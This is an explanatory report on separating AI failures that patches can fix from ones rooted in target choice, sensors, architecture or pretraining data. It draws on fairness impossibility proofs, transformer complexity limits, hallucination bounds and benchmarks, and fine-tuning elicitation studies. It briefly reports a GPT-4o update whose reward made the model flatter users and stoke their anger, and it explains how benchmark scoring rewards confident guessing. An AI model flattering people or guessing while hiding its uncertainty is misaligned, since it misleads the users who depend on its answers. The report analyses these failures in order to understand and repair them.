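# Telling AI failures that can be patched from failures built into a system's design

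## What makes a failure patchable or built in

Developers can fix some AI failures by adjusting the finished product, but others come back in a new form after every adjustment because they result from a much earlier decision about what quantity the system learns to predict, what its sensors measure, how its network is laid out, or what data it first learns from. Developers need to know which kind of failure they have before choosing a repair, which could take an afternoon or a year. Hospitals, public agencies and regulators also need to know, because they have to decide whether to believe a company that says it has fixed a fault.

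A *patch* is a change to a finished system that leaves its target, architecture and original training data unchanged. New instructions, filters and further training on chosen examples are all patches. A *built-in failure* is one that no affordable patch removes to the required standard, because its cause lies in the target, the architecture, the sensors or the original training data. A change in the required standard or in what is affordable can move the same failure from one class to the other.

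### The stages of building a system, and what can go wrong at each

Designing a system begins with a task and a *target*, the quantity that the system learns to predict or maximise. The target usually stands in for something harder to measure. A police force wants to predict crime but has records of arrests, and a university wants to predict success but has grades. If the stand-in is poor, a model can score perfectly on it and still fail the people it serves. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that purely random errors in a stand-in average out with enough data, but errors that differ between groups of people do not.

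The next stage is the sensors or, for software that reads text, the input format. A camera, microphone or blood-oxygen clip records some things and misses others, and no later stage can recover information that never reached the system.

The *architecture* is the layout of the neural network, meaning how many layers of simple processing units it has and how information passes between them. Most leading general-purpose models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of an input. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces one fault to the transformer's architecture. When a transformer writes text, each word can normally draw only on the words before it. This predisposes the model to judge the same facts differently depending on their order, whatever the training data.

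*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a broad body of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Models tend to perform poorly on whatever is scarce in the data, so they do worse in languages with little presence online. A small hospital model may have only one training run, on patient records, which serves as its pretraining.

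*Post-training* covers all training after that. It includes *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can favor bad answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, with an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the model began to flatter people and encourage their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

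Last, the developer builds a product around the model by adding written instructions, filters, links to other software, and *thresholds*, the scores above which the product acts. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen kinds of failure in applications that use language models into three groups, only one of which covers failures inside the model. Failures in the other two come from brittle prompts or from the surrounding software, as when the application calls a tool wrongly or breaks a business rule.

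A failure can have more than one source. Song and colleagues trace the human-like biases of language models to pretraining data, architecture and post-training.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, made an early attempt to sort failures by origin. They started from a list of more than 800 incidents that journalists had helped to compile, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had reportedly failed, and tagged each with a cause until four families emerged:

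- Impossible tasks, where no system could work. Their example is predictive policing, because accurate records of when and where crimes occur do not exist.
- Engineering failures: bad design, bad execution or missing safety features.
- Post-deployment failures, which appear when conditions change, attackers interfere or people use the system in unplanned ways.
- Communication failures, meaning false or inflated claims about what a product can do.

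The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the engineering, post-deployment and communication families of failures. These families help an investigator see where a failure entered, but they are less helpful for working out how to fix it. The engineering family includes both an Idaho formula for disability assistance, whose makers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and a smoke alarm that a stray wave of the hand could switch off. The formula needed better data, while the alarm needed a failsafe. Amazon's face-recognition service, which falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress to mugshots at its default setting, is classed as a communication failure, yet Amazon's answer was that police should use a higher threshold.

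### Repairs from cheapest to dearest

| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, filter or threshold | Text and rules around the model | The model itself |
| Fine-tuning | The model, using a small chosen set of examples | Target, architecture, original data |
| Continued pretraining | The model, using a large new body of data | Target, architecture, original data |
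| Retraining on different data | The model, from scratch | Architecture and usually the target |
| Redesign | Target, sensors or architecture | The task |
| Restricted use | Where, and for whom, the system runs | The fault |
| Withdrawal | The system leaves service | The need it was meant to meet |

Everything down to continued pretraining counts as a patch, but retraining and redesign do not. Restricting use prevents the situations in which a fault would appear but leaves the fault in place, and it gives up whatever good the system would have done where it no longer runs. The order is therefore only rough, because a restriction can be no burden to the developer and still deprive users of a great deal.

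Fine-tuning a model takes far less computing than training a new one from scratch. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical account of the language model of that name, gives about 235,000 hours of chip time for pretraining, 12,000 for an intermediate stage and 4,000 for post-training. The gap in calendar time is narrower. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and related stages for its larger model, against 9 days of post-training. Post-training took that long partly because it had to be run several times to find good settings. The total cost was roughly $2.75 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading commercial system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

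OpenAI tried the easier fix for the flattery first, changing the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was possible because an earlier version without the fault existed. If a fault dates from pretraining, there is usually no such version to restore.

### Why patchability is relative

A laboratory that can pay for only a short round of fine-tuning has to treat a knowledge gap as built in if fixing it would take months of continued pretraining, even though a richer laboratory could patch it. The required error rate matters as much as the budget. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current techniques can reduce the failure rates of general-purpose systems, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings need. A rate of invented facts that a novelist would tolerate may rule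 out the same model for use in a pharmacy. The range of conditions matters too. Song and colleagues note that biases developers have reduced in one context often re-emerge when the context shifts, so a real patch may cover only the situations its developers had in mind.

A failure built into one system may be absent from the next, because the developer can choose the data and architecture again. Ettinger and colleagues trained their earlier model, OLMo 2, on passages of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Olmo 3 can handle about 65,000. To make this possible, the team changed how attention works in most layers, gathered millions of long scientific documents and added a training stage for long texts, which took about one day of a 56-day build. No instruction could have enabled OLMo 2 to handle texts that long. Whether fine-tuning can fix a failure is harder to predict, since much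 depends on whether it has to supply a missing ability (*teaching*) or only bring out one the model already has (*elicitation*). Researchers can measure this difference.

### One symptom with four possible causes

A hypothetical hospital uses a triage model to score every arriving patient from 0 to 1 for the risk of serious illness, and nurses immediately see anyone who scores above 0.5. An audit against confirmed illness finds that the model misses 10% of seriously ill patients in most groups but 25% in group B. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* calls this kind of error underdiagnosis, meaning that the system wrongly declares a patient healthy and the patient doesn't get treatment when they need it most. The hospital wants to miss no more than 12% of seriously ill patients in any group, but the 25% rate alone isn't enough to tell what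 went wrong.

Perhaps the training records held too few patients from group B. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, describe a group's error as a curve that falls as records accumulate:

error = α · n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records from the group, α and β set the height and steepness of the curve, and δ is the *error floor*, the rate that the system approaches but does not go below. Suppose the model was trained on 1,000 group B records, with β at 0.5 and a floor of 8%. The shortage of records then accounts for 17 percentage points of the 25% miss rate. Four times as many records would halve those 17 points, and about 18,000 records in total would bring the miss rate down to 12%. The hospital can collect the additional records and fine-tune the model on them.

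If the floor is 15% instead, no number of records will reach 12%, though 4,000 would be enough if the hospital could accept 20%. Whether the model is patchable therefore depends on the standard as well as the floor. Chen and colleagues found both components in real data. When they predicted income from census records, increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%, but they estimated from fitted curves that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. They also warn that the floor, which the hospital most wants to know, is hard to estimate from samples of practical size.

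The model may instead have learned to predict the wrong target. If it predicts the cost of care, and group B's patients receive less care for the same disease, their lower bills make them look healthier than they are. *AI Triage in Primary Care* reports that algorithms that relied on cost under-triaged Black patients in this way. Adding more records would repeat the error. Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary engineers. One improves a smile detector that misses women's smiles by adding photographs of women. Her colleague tries the same method on a hiring model that learned from human ratings of candidates, but it doesn't help because the ratings are a poor measure of ability. The triage model would need retraining on a new label, such as a confirmed diagnosis. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that diagnoses can reflect clinicians'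 judgement and local resources as well as disease, so they need checking too.

A third possible source of error is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through a finger. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is based partly on concern that skin pigmentation affects the clip's accuracy. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, which found that scoring by oxygen level detected roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow for Black participants than for white ones. The hospital's options depend on the form of the error. If the clip consistently reads three points too high for patients whom the hospital can identify, software can subtract three. But software can't distinguish a safe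 patient from an endangered one if both produce the same reading and nothing else in the record separates them. Chen and colleagues class this as noise, which only an additional measurement can reduce, so the hospital needs better clips or blood samples.

The scores may instead be sound and the cut-off wrong. Suppose many ill patients in group B score between 0.4 and 0.5. Lowering their cut-off to 0.4 catches them the same day, but also puts more healthy people near the front of the queue. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* reports a test of X-ray models in which Glocker and colleagues set one cut-off for all patients, chosen to give an overall false-alarm rate of 20%. Performance at detecting fluid around the lungs, measured as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. That gap does not prove that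 the cut-off was the cause, because a model that ranks one group's patients poorly will perform badly for them at any cut-off.

It makes sense to run the quickest and least expensive checks first. The hospital can try new cut-offs on stored scores in an afternoon, then compare its labels with confirmed diagnoses and its clips with blood samples before paying for 17,000 more records.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

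Suppose the target is wrong and the hospital keeps adding records. The model goes on missing a quarter of the seriously ill patients in group B while the staff wait for the next round. Each round takes little computing, which encourages the hospital to keep trying. On the *EngGPT2* figures, post-training takes about a sixtieth of the computing that a full rebuild does, so if computing were the only consideration, a patch would be worth trying even with a one-in-fifty chance of success. But this calculation leaves out the harm to patients during the trial. It also treats each attempt as independent, when three failed patches are a reason to expect a fourth to fail.

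Scrapping a system that a patch would have fixed does a different kind of harm. If only the cut-off was wrong, the hospital loses a model that ranked patients well and goes back to its previous method, which may have missed more of them. It also has to pay for a replacement. If the same committee again picks a single cut-off for all patients, the new model may well miss the same people.

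## Proofs that a design cannot meet a requirement

A failed patch is weak evidence that the next one will fail, because a developer can always try more data or a different reward. An impossibility proof covers every attempt of a given kind at once. It shows that no system satisfying a stated set of assumptions can meet a certain requirement. If the assumptions hold for a real product, its developer can stop trying patches that leave them in place. The developer can also use the assumptions to look for a repair, since the proof no longer applies if a change breaks any one of them.

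### Equal error rates for unequal groups

Some US courts use software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. One such tool, COMPAS, scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings can be true, because when groups reoffend at different rates, equally reliable labels make some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

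The proof needs four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p, the *base rate*: the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*: the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the *false negative rate*: the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR, the *false positive rate*: the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

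In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels (1 − FNR) × pN of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly labelled high risk, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool correctly labels 350 of them high-risk and wrongly labels 150 others, which is 30% of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group, 200 people reoffend. The tool correctly labels 140 of them and wrongly labels 60 others, which is 7.5% of the 800 who do not reoffend. People who do not reoffend are therefore four times as likely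 to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the label is right 70% of the time in both.

Better data can shrink this gap, but no amount of data can remove it, because the identity holds for any table of predictions and outcomes, however the developer produced the predictions. With a PPV of 0.9, the two false positive rates would fall to 7.8% and 1.9%, but the first would still be four times the second. The developer could force both rates to 7.5% while keeping the PPV at 0.7, but only by missing 82.5% of the reoffenders in the first group. This trade-off disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool never wrongly labels anyone high risk.

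Chouldechova checked the argument on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. A large imbalance remained at a higher cut-off for "high risk", which some critics preferred because they thought ProPublica's was too low.

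A court could resolve the conflict by requiring equal error rates instead of equal reliability. If both groups in the example had a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%, then 78% of the people labelled high risk in the first group would reoffend, but only 47% in the second. A judge would have to read the same label differently depending on the group. Dropping the cut-off and showing judges the raw score doesn't avoid the choice. Chouldechova describes a similar result by Kleinberg and colleagues. In that result, if a given score carries the same chance of reoffending in both groups, the average scores of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders cannot both match across groups. This also assumes unequal base rates and imperfect prediction.

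Two other changes affect how much the gap matters, and neither is a patch to the model. One is to use risk scores to decide who gets help, as some agencies do, because a false positive then does less harm than it does in sentencing. The other is to choose a better prediction target, which would narrow the difference in p if the official records behind the base rates are more complete for one group.

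### What a transformer can compute before it answers

Chouldechova's identity applies to any yes-or-no prediction, but other proofs concern a particular architecture. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on all positions in the text at once. A longer input therefore adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. Some problems seem to need more steps as they grow. For example, a person tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups updates its position after each swap, so a longer list of swaps takes more steps.

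Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that a circuit of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, provided that the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Three kinds of problem probably lie outside TC0:

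- imitating every *finite automaton*, a machine that has a fixed number of states and changes state with each symbol it reads, as in the cup game;
- deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links;
- solving systems of linear equations.

"Probably" is needed because the argument rests on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists accept. It also assumes that the network stores numbers with limited precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, finds that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC0.

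These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. A deep model might follow fifty swaps perfectly, and the theorem implies only that it must fail on some longer list. Fine-tuning on more cup games may raise the length at which errors begin, but it cannot remove the limit while the model must answer immediately.

The way out is to let the model write intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through the network. In the cup game the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass has to combine only the last position with the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for an input of length n:

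| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
| About n | Any finite automaton, including the cup game |
| About n² | Whether a route exists through one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results come from showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. The machine reads and writes on a tape, and the difficulty is recovering what it last wrote at its current position. The transformer can work out that position by adding up the earlier moves, which it has written down, and then use attention to find the latest entry for that position.

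The construction assumes a transformer that differs slightly from the standard one in how it normalises numbers and which positions it attends to. It also proves only that suitable settings of the network exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would often be impractical.

A limit in the architecture can therefore have a simple remedy. If a model has already learned to reason in writing, telling it to work step by step may be enough. But the same failure is built in if the product has to answer in a single pass, perhaps because its users cannot wait.

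But when a model answers wrongly without first writing out its reasoning, the limit in the theorem isn't necessarily the cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in writing, spelled the word out and found one. Counting is within TC0, so no theorem rules out a correct answer from V3. One likely obstacle is that the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters. Writing out the steps helped here too, so the fact that it helps doesn't identify the cause of a failure.

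### Why learning from text leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues' paper is mainly about *hallucination*, the production of plausible false statements. They prove a lower bound on how often a *base model*, a model that has only been pretrained, hallucinates. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors.

Their argument turns writing into a problem of telling true from false. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements from the training source and half of random false ones. Anyone can use a base model to take this test by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model often misjudges statements in the test, it must also produce false statements when it writes:

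error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − calibration gap

The second term is usually small. A question about a birthday has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term is about half a percentage point. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it rates above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training source. Pretraining tends to make this gap small, because a model that produces those statements too often or too rarely could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities.

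A good model rarely misjudges spelling, because spelling follows patterns, so the bound is close to zero. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such gaps a model has by using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The model may well get the facts that appeared once right, since they are used only to estimate how much is missing.

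A base model should therefore give false answers to at least about 20% of such questions. The exact theorem subtracts the calibration gap and two other terms from the share of facts seen once. The first term is the half-point above, and the second is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the second term is also about half a point, which leaves a minimum of roughly 19% before subtracting the calibration gap. With 10,000 examples, it is 90 points, so the theorem gives no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that nearly reaches the bound, so a much stronger bound is impossible under the same assumptions.

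The proofs define "false" differently. *Innovation*, a paper from May 2026, examines the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is a statement that the training source could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but assumes all the training text is valid. Real training text includes falsehoods, which a base model may repeat, so its error rate could be higher than the bound.

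The theorem allows a model to avoid hallucinating if its calibration gap is large. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Its calibration gap would be large because people in ordinary text answer questions far more often than they decline. The theorem also allows a base model to say "I don't know", but pretraining teaches the model to do so about as often as its training text does. Post-training can teach it to decline whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

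"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that finished models still guess because of how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined were scored this way. A developer that trains its model to do well on them will reward guessing.

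"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then expects c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only if c is greater than t. The penalty is one point for a target of 50% and nine points for a target of 90%.

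### How often finished models guess

If the bound for base models largely determined how finished products behave, leading models trained on vast amounts of similar text should guess at similar rates. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has figures on this from a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model gets short factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without access to search. The model's instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

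The company defines its hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the remaining questions. The rate is an imperfect measure of guessing because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer, and a falsehood that the model learned from its training text counts as a guess.

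In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All the models were set to reason for the longest or nearly the longest time available. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so its high rate is not due to an unusual lack of knowledge.

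The October figures also make it possible to work out how many wrong answers a user would see in 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |

The 65% figure follows from Opus 5.5's rate and its net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

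Argon's low hallucination rate shows that a leading model can decline most of the questions it would get wrong, so the mathematics doesn't force a rate of 50% or more. The differences between models probably come largely from post-training, where developers decide how to reward a guess. The figures can't prove this, because the models also differ in size and training data. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Jackson and colleagues found that, among models of published size, larger ones knew more but did not consistently guess less. In their 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%.

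Small differences between models deserve less weight. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15% on an older set of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) then dropped questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. Argon's rate fell to 4% on the new set, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%.

Declining also loses some correct answers, since some guesses would have been right. Argon answered 50% of the older questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%, although part of that difference may come from knowledge rather than caution. Their net scores were almost the same, at 42 and 43. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. For a pharmacist who wants 90% confidence, the penalty should be nine points. On the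 October figures, that penalty would give Argon about 29 points, Carbon 16 and Opus 5.5 −91, whereas the ordinary net score puts Carbon first and Argon last. The models were not told of this penalty before the test, and they might have declined more often if they had been.

Post-training can change whether a model admits that it doesn't know an answer, but it does much less to expand what the model knows. Argon failed to answer 52% of the questions correctly. Where an answer depends on arbitrary facts absent from its training text, training it to decline won't supply them. A user who needs those answers needs a model trained on more data or one with access to a search tool.

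### Reading a theorem about a component as a verdict on a system

A proof about one component may not apply to the whole product, and the usual mistake is to assume that it does. *Nature* and *Scientific American*, for example, have run headlines saying that AI hallucinations can't be stopped. The bound in Kalai and colleagues' paper applies to a base model, and hardly anyone uses a base model directly. A commercial chatbot has had post-training and may be able to search the web, run programs and check its answers before showing them. The limit on single-pass computation likewise doesn't apply to a product that can write a short program to track the cups.

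Some proofs cover the whole system. Chouldechova's identity applies to a judge's final decisions as much as to the software's labels, so it still holds when a person makes the decision. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a request to decrypt a message. If the cipher is secure, no combination of models and tools running on ordinary computers can reliably answer, although the system can still say that it doesn't know. To decide how much of a system a proof covers, an investigator has to check what the proof assumes and whether other parts of the product violate any of those assumptions.

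The opposite mistake is to assume that a developer has avoided a proven limit just because a way to avoid it exists. Search, for example, can supply a missing fact, but Kalai and colleagues point out that training with right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a model for guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive. A company that cites its search tool in response to an impossibility proof therefore still has to measure how often the complete product gives false answers, including on questions where the search fails.

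## Fine-tuning trials that test whether an ability is already there

Most failures aren't covered by any known impossibility proof, so developers have to find out by experiment whether a patch will work. The most direct experiment is to fine-tune the model on correct examples and see how many it takes to fix the failure. If one or two are enough, the model probably had the ability already and the training only brought it out. Slow improvement over hundreds of examples suggests that the model is learning something new, which costs more and may exceed the developer's budget. If nothing improves, the cause may be the system's design or a poor trial.

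### Measuring how much a model has to learn

The final score doesn't show whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it, because both can take a model from the same low score to the same high one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how much information the model takes in during fine-tuning, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Their measure, *excess description length* (EDL), starts from the model's *loss* on an example, which is −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. A probability of 25% means a loss of 2 bits, and 93% means about 0.1 bits.

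To calculate EDL, a developer:

1. records the model's loss on the first example before training on it;
2. trains the model on that example, then repeats both steps for every other example in turn;
3. finishes the training, which may mean going through the same examples several more times;
4. measures the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind (the final test loss);
5. subtracts the final test loss from each recorded loss and adds up the differences.

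EDL = sum over examples of (loss before training on that example − final test loss)

Suppose a developer fine-tunes two models on 1,000 examples each. Both start with a loss of 2 bits and finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 bits after one example, so that example contributes about 1.9 bits to EDL and the other 999 contribute nothing. The second model's loss falls evenly over the first 500 examples, which average 0.95 bits above the final level, so its EDL is about 475 bits. Both models improved equally, but the second absorbed 250 times as much information, which suggests that fine-tuning taught it the ability.

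One example can have a large effect because it can show the model which of several possible tasks to do. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all fair responses to "What is 2 + 2?". A model that can already add may need only one example to learn that the developer wants the number.

A low EDL isn't enough to establish elicitation, because EDL is also low when the model learns nothing useful. When Donoway and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero. A developer therefore has to compare EDL with the improvement in performance.

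Repeating the trial with different numbers of examples provides another check. Donoway and colleagues describe a simplified case of teaching in which a task consists of K separate facts and each example covers one of them at random:

EDL per example = (K × Δ ÷ n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

Here n is the number of examples and Δ is the drop in loss once the model has seen a fact. With 100 facts and a drop of 1.9 bits, the results look very different from those for a model that needs only one example:

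| Examples in the trial | EDL per example, elicitation | EDL per example, teaching 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 180 | 0.011 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 bits | 0.19 bits |

In elicitation, the figure falls from the start. In teaching, it rises at first because each new fact helps with more of the test questions, and it falls only when further examples mostly repeat facts the model has seen. Real training is messier, but Donoway and colleagues report the same two patterns in models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

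Their most persuasive evidence is an experiment in which they controlled whether the models already had the ability. They first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols, and then fine-tuned them on a task that required it. The models needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information than without the earlier training, and the pattern changed from that of teaching a new ability to that of eliciting an existing one.

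Answer format and training settings can both distort the measurement. A model may get the answer right but write "Paris" where the test requires "The answer is Paris", so some of the early fall in loss comes from learning the format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. If a lower learning rate, which means smaller adjustments after each example, spread the first model's improvement evenly over 20 examples, EDL would rise from 1.9 to 19 bits even though the model had the same ability. Developers should therefore keep the training method fixed when they compare models or tasks. So far, the theory covers only training on correct answers, not reinforcement learning.

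### How little training can bring an ability out

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, applies EDL to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to restore much of its best performance. When a model lacked the ability, it took orders of magnitude more information to teach it to a comparable level.

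Another way to limit what a model can learn is to let training change only a few of its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. Large models have billions of them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, so most of the ability must have been in the rest of the network. These percentages only measure progress towards the fully fine-tuned model's performance, so closing the whole gap won't fix a failure that full fine-tuning leaves in place.

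The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 parameters (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning and brought an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 to 91% accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. A developer who tried only supervised fine-tuning could greatly overestimate how much the model lacked.

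Whether a small trial works can depend on the size of the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse. A likely explanation is that the largest model had already learned much of the ability in pretraining. Its greater room for new information doesn't explain the difference, because it also improved substantially when training could adjust only a tiny add-on to the network.

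The smaller models got better at predicting held-out worked solutions but didn't solve more problems. EDL is also calculated from prediction loss, so it could show learning in a case like this while the failure remained. A developer should also check the rate of correct answers.

### Supplying the idea that a model failed to find

These trials give one result for a whole task, but a developer may want to know which individual failures further training will fix. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Primitive*, looked for a way to predict this. They told a model the key idea for a problem it had failed, then tested whether it could solve the problem.

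The study started with 200 mathematics problems from a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. GPT-5.4 drafted the key idea for each problem from its text, answer and reference solution. The idea had to explain why the problem could be solved, for example by naming a quantity that stays constant, without giving a full proof or a routine calculation. Three people with graduate training in mathematics reviewed the drafts and dropped 18 unsuitable problems, leaving 182.

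All 12 models in the study scored higher when given the key idea, by 18 to 30 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, went from 38% to 62%. Most of the models were poor at finding the idea themselves but good at recognising it in a finished solution. Qwen3.6-27B found it for 25% of the problems and extracted it from a correct solution for 92%.

GPT-5.4 had seen the answers when it drafted the ideas, so some of them may have revealed too much. To check this, Xing and colleagues gave three models hints that GPT-5.4 wrote from the problem alone. These hints raised scores by 12 to 16 points, compared with 21 to 26 for the reviewed ideas. A step-by-step plan from GPT-5.4 added only 3 to 10 points. Asking a model to state its own key idea first barely changed the scores of two models and lowered the third's by 12 points, so the benefit doesn't come simply from dividing the task into two steps.

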